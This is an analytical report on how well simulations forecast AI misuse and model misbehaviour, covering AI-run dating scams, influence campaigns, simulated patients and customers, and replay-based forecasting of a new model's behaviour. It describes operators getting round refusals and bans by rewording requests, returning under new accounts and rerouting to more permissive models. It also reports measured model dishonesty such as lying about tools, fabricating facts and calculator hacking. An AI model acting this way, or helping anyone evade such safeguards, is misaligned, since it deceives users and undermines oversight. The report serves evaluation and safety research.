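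The simulation is a poor guide to how many people a real campaign would reach. A fifth of the simulated population worked for the campaign, and half of each user's feed came from randomly chosen accounts that the user did not follow, so campaign posts were almost certain to find an audience. Orlando and colleagues plan to calibrate the campaigners on real influence operations.

### What the companies recorded

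The adversaries in the threat reports are far more varied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its nine influence cases involve governments, state media, firms that sell propaganda, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition movement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, four of which probably originated in China. Another was a scam, probably from Cambodia, that offered people fake jobs.

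People who misused the models often asked them to do office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam in which fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT most often for translation. Anthropic reports that a Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts and score staff. A simulated adversary that only posts and chats does none of this work, although it may be where AI saves a real operation the most money.

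Most of the recorded misuse involved attackers using AI to do familiar work faster, though the reports give no basis for an exact share. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google, wrote that until January 2025 attackers had used its Gemini model mostly to be more productive. In October 2025 OpenAI likewise described adversaries fitting AI into their existing routines, and IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company had seen no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities. Even in September 2026, Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks it described relied on an entirely new technique, although their cost and speed had changed.

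The clearest new forms of misuse are in hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time found an attack that exploits a previously unknown software flaw and that it believes was developed with AI. Neither simulation covers hacking, so neither could have predicted these. In fraud, the main change is that a model can now hold thousands of conversations with victims on its own.

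The reports are a biased sample because they cover only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the reports may make misuse look more inventive than it usually is. Careful adversaries and people who run a model on their own computers are less likely to appear. Anthropic also can't follow an influence operation once it goes live, so it relies on outside research to learn what happens next.

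Despite this bias, one well-documented campaign that used a route missing from a simulation is enough to show that the simulation is incomplete. But if a simulation contains behaviour that no company has reported, such as fraud agents forming a team without a human in charge, that is only weak evidence against it, because people may not have tried it yet or may not have been caught.

### Three campaigns

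In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting and did not know that three in four profiles were artificial. Gig workers played the rest and handled tasks that Claude could not, such as live video calls.

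Ren and colleagues' simulation includes the real operation's goal of making money and its slow building of trust in private. It also suggests why fraudsters would keep conversations going, since DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 10.8 percent when conversations were limited to 5 rounds to 60.2 percent when the limit was 40. But the real operation was a business with staff and software, which the simulation lacks. The way it made money is also missing. The studio owned the apps and charged for messages, while the simulated fraudsters had to work on someone else's platform and ask for a transfer. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded tools and anything outside the platform.

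The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The simulated models also rarely refused, but they had been told openly to commit fraud. Refusals were therefore rare for different reasons, and a model trained to refuse open instructions to commit fraud might still have followed the studio's instructions.

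Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot in August 2025, three months before Ren and colleagues published their results, so the simulation was not the first warning of this kind of misuse either.

A French advertising agency ran the campaign that most resembles Orlando and colleagues' simulation. It used Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fake news sites, and promoted the sites through matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On one day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another.

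The simulated campaigners also reposted one another and repeated the same message, but the mechanism was different. A single operator controlled the real accounts, so they did not have to discover who their teammates were. The real agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, while the simulated campaigners all supported one candidate. The simulation also has no fake news sites, which were a large part of how the real campaign operated.

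Most of the agency's articles attracted little visible engagement, whereas simulated campaign posts received about one repost each from ordinary users. Anthropic disrupted the operation early, which may explain some of the difference, but it found the same lack of engagement in most of the influence content it investigated. The widest genuine reach came through established state media. OpenAI found that AI-written posts from the same batch could receive tens of thousands of views or almost none, probably depending mainly on how popular the posting account was. A simulation that guarantees every campaign an audience leaves out the work of attracting one, which may be the hardest part of running a campaign.

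The remaining case is a Chinese operation against the Japanese prime minister. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. These reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers.

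The real campaign's goal closely resembles the one Orlando and colleagues simulated, except that it was to attack a politician rather than support one. The two campaigns otherwise have little in common. The simulated campaigners could post, comment, repost, like and follow, while the real organisation also forged documents and filed false complaints against its critics' accounts. Most importantly, neither simulation lets an adversary go elsewhere after a refusal. A developer would have counted the model's refusal in the real case as a success, and the model itself did behave correctly, but the refusal apparently did not prevent the campaign.

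### Numbers, skill, alternatives and costs

Both simulations set the share of adversaries in advance, at 9 percent of the population for fraud and 20 percent for influence. Threat reports can't supply the real number because they cover only accounts that were caught. In a separate study of hacking, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The total would be 1,040 if those were 80 percent of all such accounts, and 4,160 if they were 20 percent. Accounts also don't match adversaries one to one. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while the dating studio ran thousands of personas.

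The skill of simulated adversaries is just as hard to set. Goldstein and Sastry list adversaries' skills, resources and intentions among the things that are hard to find out. In the fraud simulation, the same language model plays every fraudster in a run, so they all have the same skill, whereas real operators differ. The relevant skill may also be changing. Anthropic concluded from the 832 accounts that high-risk hackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI systems to work together, rather than in technical ability.

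The effect of releasing a model also depends on the alternatives. The dating studio used several companies' models for different tasks. If fraudsters can already get equally good text from another company, a new model may be involved in many frauds but cause few additional ones, so Goldstein and Sastry include the marginal benefit to bad actors under performance. Ren and colleagues compared AI models with one another, but not with a human scammer or a fixed script, so their results do not show how much any of the models would add.

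A change in cost can abruptly change the number of scam attempts. Suppose one scam conversation in 1,000 brings in $500, an average of 50 cents per conversation. If paying someone to chat costs $2 per conversation, the scam loses money and nobody runs it. If a model cuts the cost to 10 cents, each conversation earns an average profit of 40 cents, and the scammer will start as many as possible, even if the model is no more persuasive than the person it replaces. Anthropic similarly argues that cheaper labour makes it worthwhile to hack targets that previously weren't worth the effort. The simulated fraudsters have no budget, so they attack whether or not it is profitable.

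Real scammers also spend money to find victims. A Cambodian operation that OpenAI disrupted bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in luxury goods. OpenAI believes these adverts did much to attract victims. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

### How adversaries adapt

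Ren and colleagues tested their simulated fraudsters against defences. When the platform added warnings to fraudulent posts and private chats, the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 15 to 10 percent, but the share of conversations ending in fraud rose from 45.8 to 50 percent. They interpret the rise as a sign that the fraudsters had adapted.

The evidence for this is weak. A rate of 45.8 percent would match 11 successes in 24 conversations, and one more success would raise it to 50 percent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate fell after the warnings. Even the drop in victims is uncertain, because Ren and colleagues report 11, 12 and 15 percent in different places for what appears to be the same set-up without warnings.

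Banning fraudsters worked much better. A language model read the users' public activity and removed suspicious accounts, which cut the share of users defrauded from 15 to 3 percent. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no innocent users. However, if that result comes from a single population of 100 ordinary users, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a platform where one account in a thousand belongs to a fraudster would ban about 40 innocent users for every fraudster it caught.

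In the simulation, a banned fraudster also never returns. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave biologists covert access to its models from countries where it does not offer them. The operator returned within days, then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. If a scammer works for ten days before each ban and returns three days later, he loses only 23 percent of his working time, far less than the 80 percent fall in victims in the simulation.

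When Claude refused to help a commercial operation aimed at Malaysian voters, the operator negotiated milder wording for its requests and kept building. Several influence operations that OpenAI found removed punctuation that made their text look AI-written. In simulations, Facebook's trained scammer bots could learn by trial and error, but the language-model fraudsters can only respond within a single run, using the actions their builders gave them.

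Adversaries also learn from one another, as the spread of sexualised images made with Grok in early 2026 illustrates. In November 2025, Anthropic described a largely autonomous hacking method that it had seen in one suspected state campaign. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of hacker it investigated, and publicly available software had helped the method spread. A simulation with a fixed number of adversaries cannot reproduce this growth. Developers could make simulations more realistic by using their enforcement records to estimate how quickly banned operators return and new methods spread, though only among the adversaries they recognise.

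## Simulated users compared with real people in medicine and customer service

A fraud simulation also needs ordinary users as targets, and Ren and colleagues' results depended heavily on which language model simulated them. Unlike fraudsters, ordinary users are easy to recruit, so researchers can give real and simulated users the same task and AI system and compare the results. Several studies did this in 2026 for medical advice and customer service.

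### A medical trial with ten scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each giving a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, choosing from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

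The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person chose a level of care for up to two scenarios and named the conditions behind each choice.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to slightly under half of cases. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care.

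The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, because people had not told them everything. People then often left the right suggestion out of their final answers, which is understandable because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34 percent of the suggestions were correct.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. In two other conversations, participants with the headache scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

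### The same trial with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages short and not invent symptoms. It read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all.

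| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced a little over half of the fall in naming conditions, but none of the fall in choosing the right care. A developer who compared the simulated 60.7 percent with the control group's result would have concluded that chatbots help people identify their condition, but people who used chatbots in the trial did worse than the control group.

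The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people differed much more. If a chatbot's wording misleads one person in ten, ten simulated patients who all react alike probably won't reveal the problem.

A simulation with the wrong success rate could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hardest. To test this, Bean and colleagues plotted people's accuracy on each scenario against simulated patients' accuracy, separately for each chatbot, and fitted a straight line through the points. The line's slope is the average rise in people's accuracy for each extra percentage point of simulated accuracy. If simulated patients did 50 points better on one scenario than on another, a slope of 1 would predict that people also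 do 50 points better, and a slope of 0 would predict no difference.

For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 with GPT-4o, −0.17 with Llama 3 and −0.01 with Command R+. The simulated results did not indicate which scenarios people would find hard. With only ten points per line, the margins of error are wide (±0.29 to ±0.51), so a weak relationship is possible.

For the level of care, the slopes were higher, at 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20. Bean and colleagues call this weakly predictive, but the slopes may understate how well the simulation ranked the scenarios, because simulated accuracy was nearly always 0 or 100 percent. If people's accuracy ranged only from 20 to 60 percent, the slope could hardly exceed 0.4 even with a perfect ranking.

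The human results are also an imperfect standard, because the participants read about symptoms they didn't have. Someone with a real headache may describe it more fully, or less clearly because they are afraid.

### Real customers on tau-bench

Tau-bench is a widely used test of AI customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent can look up and alter the company's records but has to follow its policies. A program then checks whether the final records are correct.

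Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 recruited participants. Three different participants attempted each of the test's 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers.

The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. A developer who used the most favourable simulator would have seen a failure rate of 22.2 percent instead of 36.4 percent, and missed about four in ten of the failures. People also judged a third of the conversations that passed the automatic check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

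### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. The index averages six scores, of which four cover behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate on tasks of different difficulty, and one covers the ratings customers give afterwards.

Each behaviour score averages several measures, and each measure compares a simulated rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

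score = 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48. A simulator that does something twice as often as people do still scores 67, so even a fairly high score can accompany a large error.

The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The researchers also compared their groups of participants with one another to find out how high a score they could reasonably expect, and got 92.7.

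| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the service | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall comes from its style and its ratings. The index weights all six scores equally, but they are not equally important for forecasting harm. A simulated customer who says "please" too often probably distorts a forecast less than one who never forgets an order number.

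Among OpenAI's GPT models, the more capable ones were better simulators as measured by the index, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other families. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher than GPT-5.1 (73.5), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 66.0.

### Four differences in behaviour

The simulated customers differed most from real people in style. People wrote short messages 29 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o, and the simulated customers were too uniformly polite.

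Simulated customers also gave more information at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated one supplied a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. One simulator, UserLM-8B, included 4.8 such details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. The agent therefore had less need to ask questions or work out what the customer meant.

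The simulators asked for clarification either too often or too rarely. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 percent of its messages, often when the task was clear, compared with 7.3 percent for people and 3.0 percent for UserLM-8B.

Finally, people were more likely to blame the agent when a conversation went badly, while simulated customers tended to politely try another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 percent of messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people. Zhou and colleagues detected these reactions by searching whole conversations for words and phrases, so the figures include some reactions unrelated to an error by the agent.

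The researchers tested only one agent with people, so the study does not show whether simulated customers would correctly rank two agents, which is the comparison developers most often need. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds.

### Differences between simulators and between populations

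Changing the simulator alone can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a developer changed simulators between two versions of an agent, the second version could appear about 9 points better without having improved.

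Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The chosen tasks varied in difficulty, and simulated customers had succeeded on them 50 percent of the time on average. American participants succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, which is reasonably close to the simulated rate. But speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6 percent of the time, and speakers of African American Vernacular English only 39.4 percent. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, Standard American English speakers succeeded 52.1 percent of the time and African American Vernacular English speakers 33.4 percent, though the latter figure comes from only 22 people.

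The simulated average was therefore almost exactly right for one group and about 11 points too high for the other. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that one group had far more trouble with the product. Among younger participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 percent, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

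Simulated customers may sometimes make an agent look worse than it is. On tasks where all five simulated attempts failed, real people succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because with so few attempts per task, a sixth might have succeeded.

The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged the user alone responsible for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated customers. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help users avoid their own.

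### Simulated security and privacy behaviour

Fraud often succeeds because someone trusts the wrong website or reveals too much. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 15 earlier studies of people into 30 tests for simulated users. The 12 models they tested had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger or newer models did not reliably do better.

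Eleven of the tests behind these averages concern behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a professional-looking one. Their scores depend on how much more common the behaviour is in one condition than in the other. If the condition makes no difference, the score is 50. If 70 percent of simulated users reveal something on the casual site and 50 percent on the professional one, the score is only 54, even if real people behaved identically. A score of 95 requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition. High scores on these tests therefore show that the simulation got the direction of an effect right, but they don't show that it got the size right.

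One question was whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the researchers wrote personas around the topic of the test, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the highest answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. With personas that described a general attitude to security, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned practical obstacles.

In a test of behaviour, however, the topic-specific personas did better. Simulated users with general security personas gave false information to a website whether or not it had a link to a privacy policy. With the topic-specific personas, which were written for the test, all 100 users gave false information when there was no link but only 21 did when there was one, which is closer to how real people had reacted.

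Li and colleagues warn that simulated users often apply security rules too strictly or behave in an idealised way. A population of such users would contain too few easy victims, so a developer might underestimate losses from fraud.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Unlike the role-players in the tau-bench studies, these customers were spending their own money. At several points in a conversation, Chen had a language model write the customer's next message based on everything said so far, then compared it with what the customer actually wrote.

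The model imitated eventual buyers well but made non-buyers too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 percent of the messages Chen examined, compared with 13.5 percent for their simulated versions. The simulated versions considered the purchase in 40.1 percent of messages, compared with 21.9 percent for the real customers. When Chen added an instruction that allowed the model to act bored or impatient, the simulated customers' average level of interest became much more realistic. But the instruction also made eventual buyers too reluctant, so the model was hardly better at identifying who would leave.

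A simulated scam victim with this fault would keep talking after a real one had left. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the most successful fraudsters did far better when conversations could run longer, so the fault could greatly inflate the predicted losses. Simulated victims may be too cautious or too patient, and a developer who does not know which error is larger cannot tell whether to raise or lower the forecast.

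### Confusion, omission and persistence

None of these comparisons involved people trying to misuse the AI system. They are still relevant to misuse because ordinary users make up most of a deployment ecosystem, and much of the harm depends on how those users react.

Confusion is one source of harm. A fraudster's advert may work because a renter misreads it or is in a hurry, but it will seem harmless in a simulation where every renter reads carefully and asks sensible questions.

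A simulation can greatly understate harm if its simulated users leave out important symptoms less often than real users do. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 20 conversations in which the user leaves out an important symptom, and in no others. If 30 percent of real users leave one out, the chatbot will give dangerous advice in 15 of every 1,000 conversations. If only 3 percent of simulated users do, the same chatbot will give dangerous advice in only 1.5 of every 1,000 simulated conversations.

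Persistence matters in simulating both honest and dishonest users, because a simulated user who accepts the first refusal cannot show whether the chatbot would comply if asked a fifth time.

Researchers can find such weaknesses by deliberately making simulated users difficult. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots that advise people how urgently they need medical care. The chatbots, based on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, correctly recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child. But when simulated users played the symptoms down, for example by mentioning reassurance they had found on the internet, the chatbots withdrew their warnings and ended the conversation. Explicit rules in the chatbots' instructions did not prevent this. The test shows only that such failures are possible, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would behave.

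### Newer models and better prompts

The medical trial has two obvious weaknesses as evidence about simulation today. Its models date from 2024, and it used one model with one simple prompt for every simulated patient. Bean and colleagues expect newer chatbots to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Newer models seem to be better at playing patients, at least in what they say about the illness. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared several models with people who play patients in medical training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers close in meaning to the human ones. However, most models followed the clinician's words too closely and tended to express more negative emotion than the people did. The comparison covers only respiratory cases, and people playing a patient from a script may leave out less than real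 patients do.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested even newer models on real conversations in which a chatbot had either agreed or disagreed with an opinion the user had stated. Each model wrote the user's next message, and Huang measured how often these messages disputed what the chatbot had said.

| | Disputed after disagreement | Disputed after agreement |
|---|---|---|
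| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five models disputed the chatbot's statements more often than people did, so simulated users are no longer always too agreeable. Disagreement raised the dispute rates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 by about as many points as it raised people's, but both models disputed statements far too often overall. The exact rates are uncertain because Huang used a language model to label the replies and tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations.

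GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken claim, Luna disputed it 58.1 percent of the time, although it was meant to play the person who had made the claim. Real users did so 12.2 percent of the time. A developer using Luna could therefore miss the harm done by a chatbot that reinforces false beliefs, because the simulated users would correct mistakes that real users accept.

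Attempts to improve the prompts have had mixed results. Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. This made its overall reaction to disagreement realistic, but it still disputed incorrect statements too often. Seshadri and colleagues found that limiting politeness made the simulation more accurate for some groups. A persona that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made some behaviours more human but lowered GPT-5-mini's User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

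### Simulators trained on real conversations

Training a model on what real users write seems more promising, though early attempts were disappointing. Zhou and colleagues studied 31 simulators, including four that developers had trained to imitate users or to sound human. None of those four scored above 67.2, and they often failed to follow the task.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, addressed this problem with a model called UserLM-2.0. They first trained it on users' messages from real chatbot conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying its assigned task and for fooling a classifier trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier regularly to keep the model from learning to exploit its weaknesses.

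A conversation counted as valid if the simulated user covered at least 80 percent of the task, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, guided only by a prompt, passed as human in 10.2 percent of conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) also reports promising results from small models trained on real support chats at a telecommunications company.

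These results are strong evidence that training on real conversations makes simulated users sound more human. They are weaker evidence that it makes them decide more like people, because a simulated user can write like a person and still trust, buy or give up when a real person wouldn't. Chen's method of comparing simulated customers with real purchases would test those decisions better.

The training data also limit what such a simulator can reveal about misuse. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on conversations that had not been marked as toxic, so it had little opportunity to learn how abusive users behave. A company could add the conversations of users it has banned, but these would have the same gaps as its threat reports. It could also replay real conversations instead of inventing users' messages, as OpenAI has done to forecast how a new model will behave.

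## OpenAI's replay of past conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes conversations that real people had with an older model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Because these people wrote their own messages, the messages are not unrealistically polite or forthcoming, as those of invented patients and customers often are. But the users cannot react to the new model. This makes the method a good comparison for agent-based simulation, where users can react but may not behave like real people.

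### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations after software has removed identifying details. They keep each sampled message and everything before it, and delete everything after it, including the older model's reply. Suppose a landlord asks the older model to describe a flat, then asks what rent the law allows, and then disputes the answer. If the question about rent is in the sample, the new model receives the request for a description, the older model's description and the question, and writes its own answer. The landlord's objection is deleted because it was about the older model's answer.

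An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list and finalise the grading instructions for every kind. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies. If it marks 20 of 100,000 replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

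Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered content that OpenAI forbids, such as sexual content or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes, but worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

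### Direction of change

OpenAI already had a test, made up of real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, that could indicate whether a harm would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared this difficult-prompt test with the simulation in the nine categories of forbidden content that both covered. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the difficult-prompt test did so in 7.

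Part of this difference comes from extremist content. None of the models produced any on the difficult prompts, so that test predicted no change three times, and each prediction counted as a miss. Without those cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult-prompt test in 7 of 10. The remaining gap may be because the difficult-prompt test is built from past failures. It measures whether a new model repeats them, which may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary requests. For example, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent of replies to the difficult prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in real use.

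Both methods did little better than chance at predicting the direction of smaller changes. The simulation got 8 of 14 right and the difficult-prompt test got 9, while guessing would get about 7. Also, nine of the 13 large changes came from the earlier releases, whose outcomes were already known. The blind forecasts for GPT-5.4 were right about the other four, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample.

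### Rates, and the assumption that nothing changes

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

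These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test, and any forecast that roughly preserves such differences will correlate highly with the actual rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

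The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
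| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave a more accurate forecast than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group because large changes matter most. But using the previous model's rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly in that group, and a developer cannot know in advance which categories will be in it.

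The developer does know where the forecast predicts a large change. In five categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was less than half or more than double GPT-5.2's observed rate. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in three of them. In the other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall but the rate rose, so a developer would have been wrong to worry less about them because of the forecast.

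### Scoring the registered forecasts

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, which means that they lodged the predictions and the rules for judging them before looking at the results. For each category, the rules assign a penalty:

penalty = −[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Here *N* is the number of real replies in the sample, *K* is the number that show the behaviour, and *p* is the forecast rate. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty by giving the true rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 35 of 100,000 replies, roughly the rate for calculator hacking. Before dividing by *N*, the penalty is 314 for a perfect forecast, 330 for GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000, and 386 for the simulation's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000. A forecast of zero would have an infinite penalty, so the researchers add half a case to every count before turning it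 into a forecast.

The researchers predicted that the simulation's forecasts would have a lower average penalty than forecasts based on either the previous model's rate or the difficult prompts. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, six days before the earliest conversation used to check them. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. One was in the difficult-prompt estimates, and correcting it made those estimates stronger. The other was a copying error that had favoured the simulation by putting GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

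| Version | Better than previous rate | *p*-value | Better than difficult prompts | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. The simulation had a lower average penalty than the previous rate only with the forecasts of 20 April, and that difference was not statistically significant. The simulation seems to forecast better than the difficult prompts, but Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts preceded the release, and they were not significantly better than either alternative.

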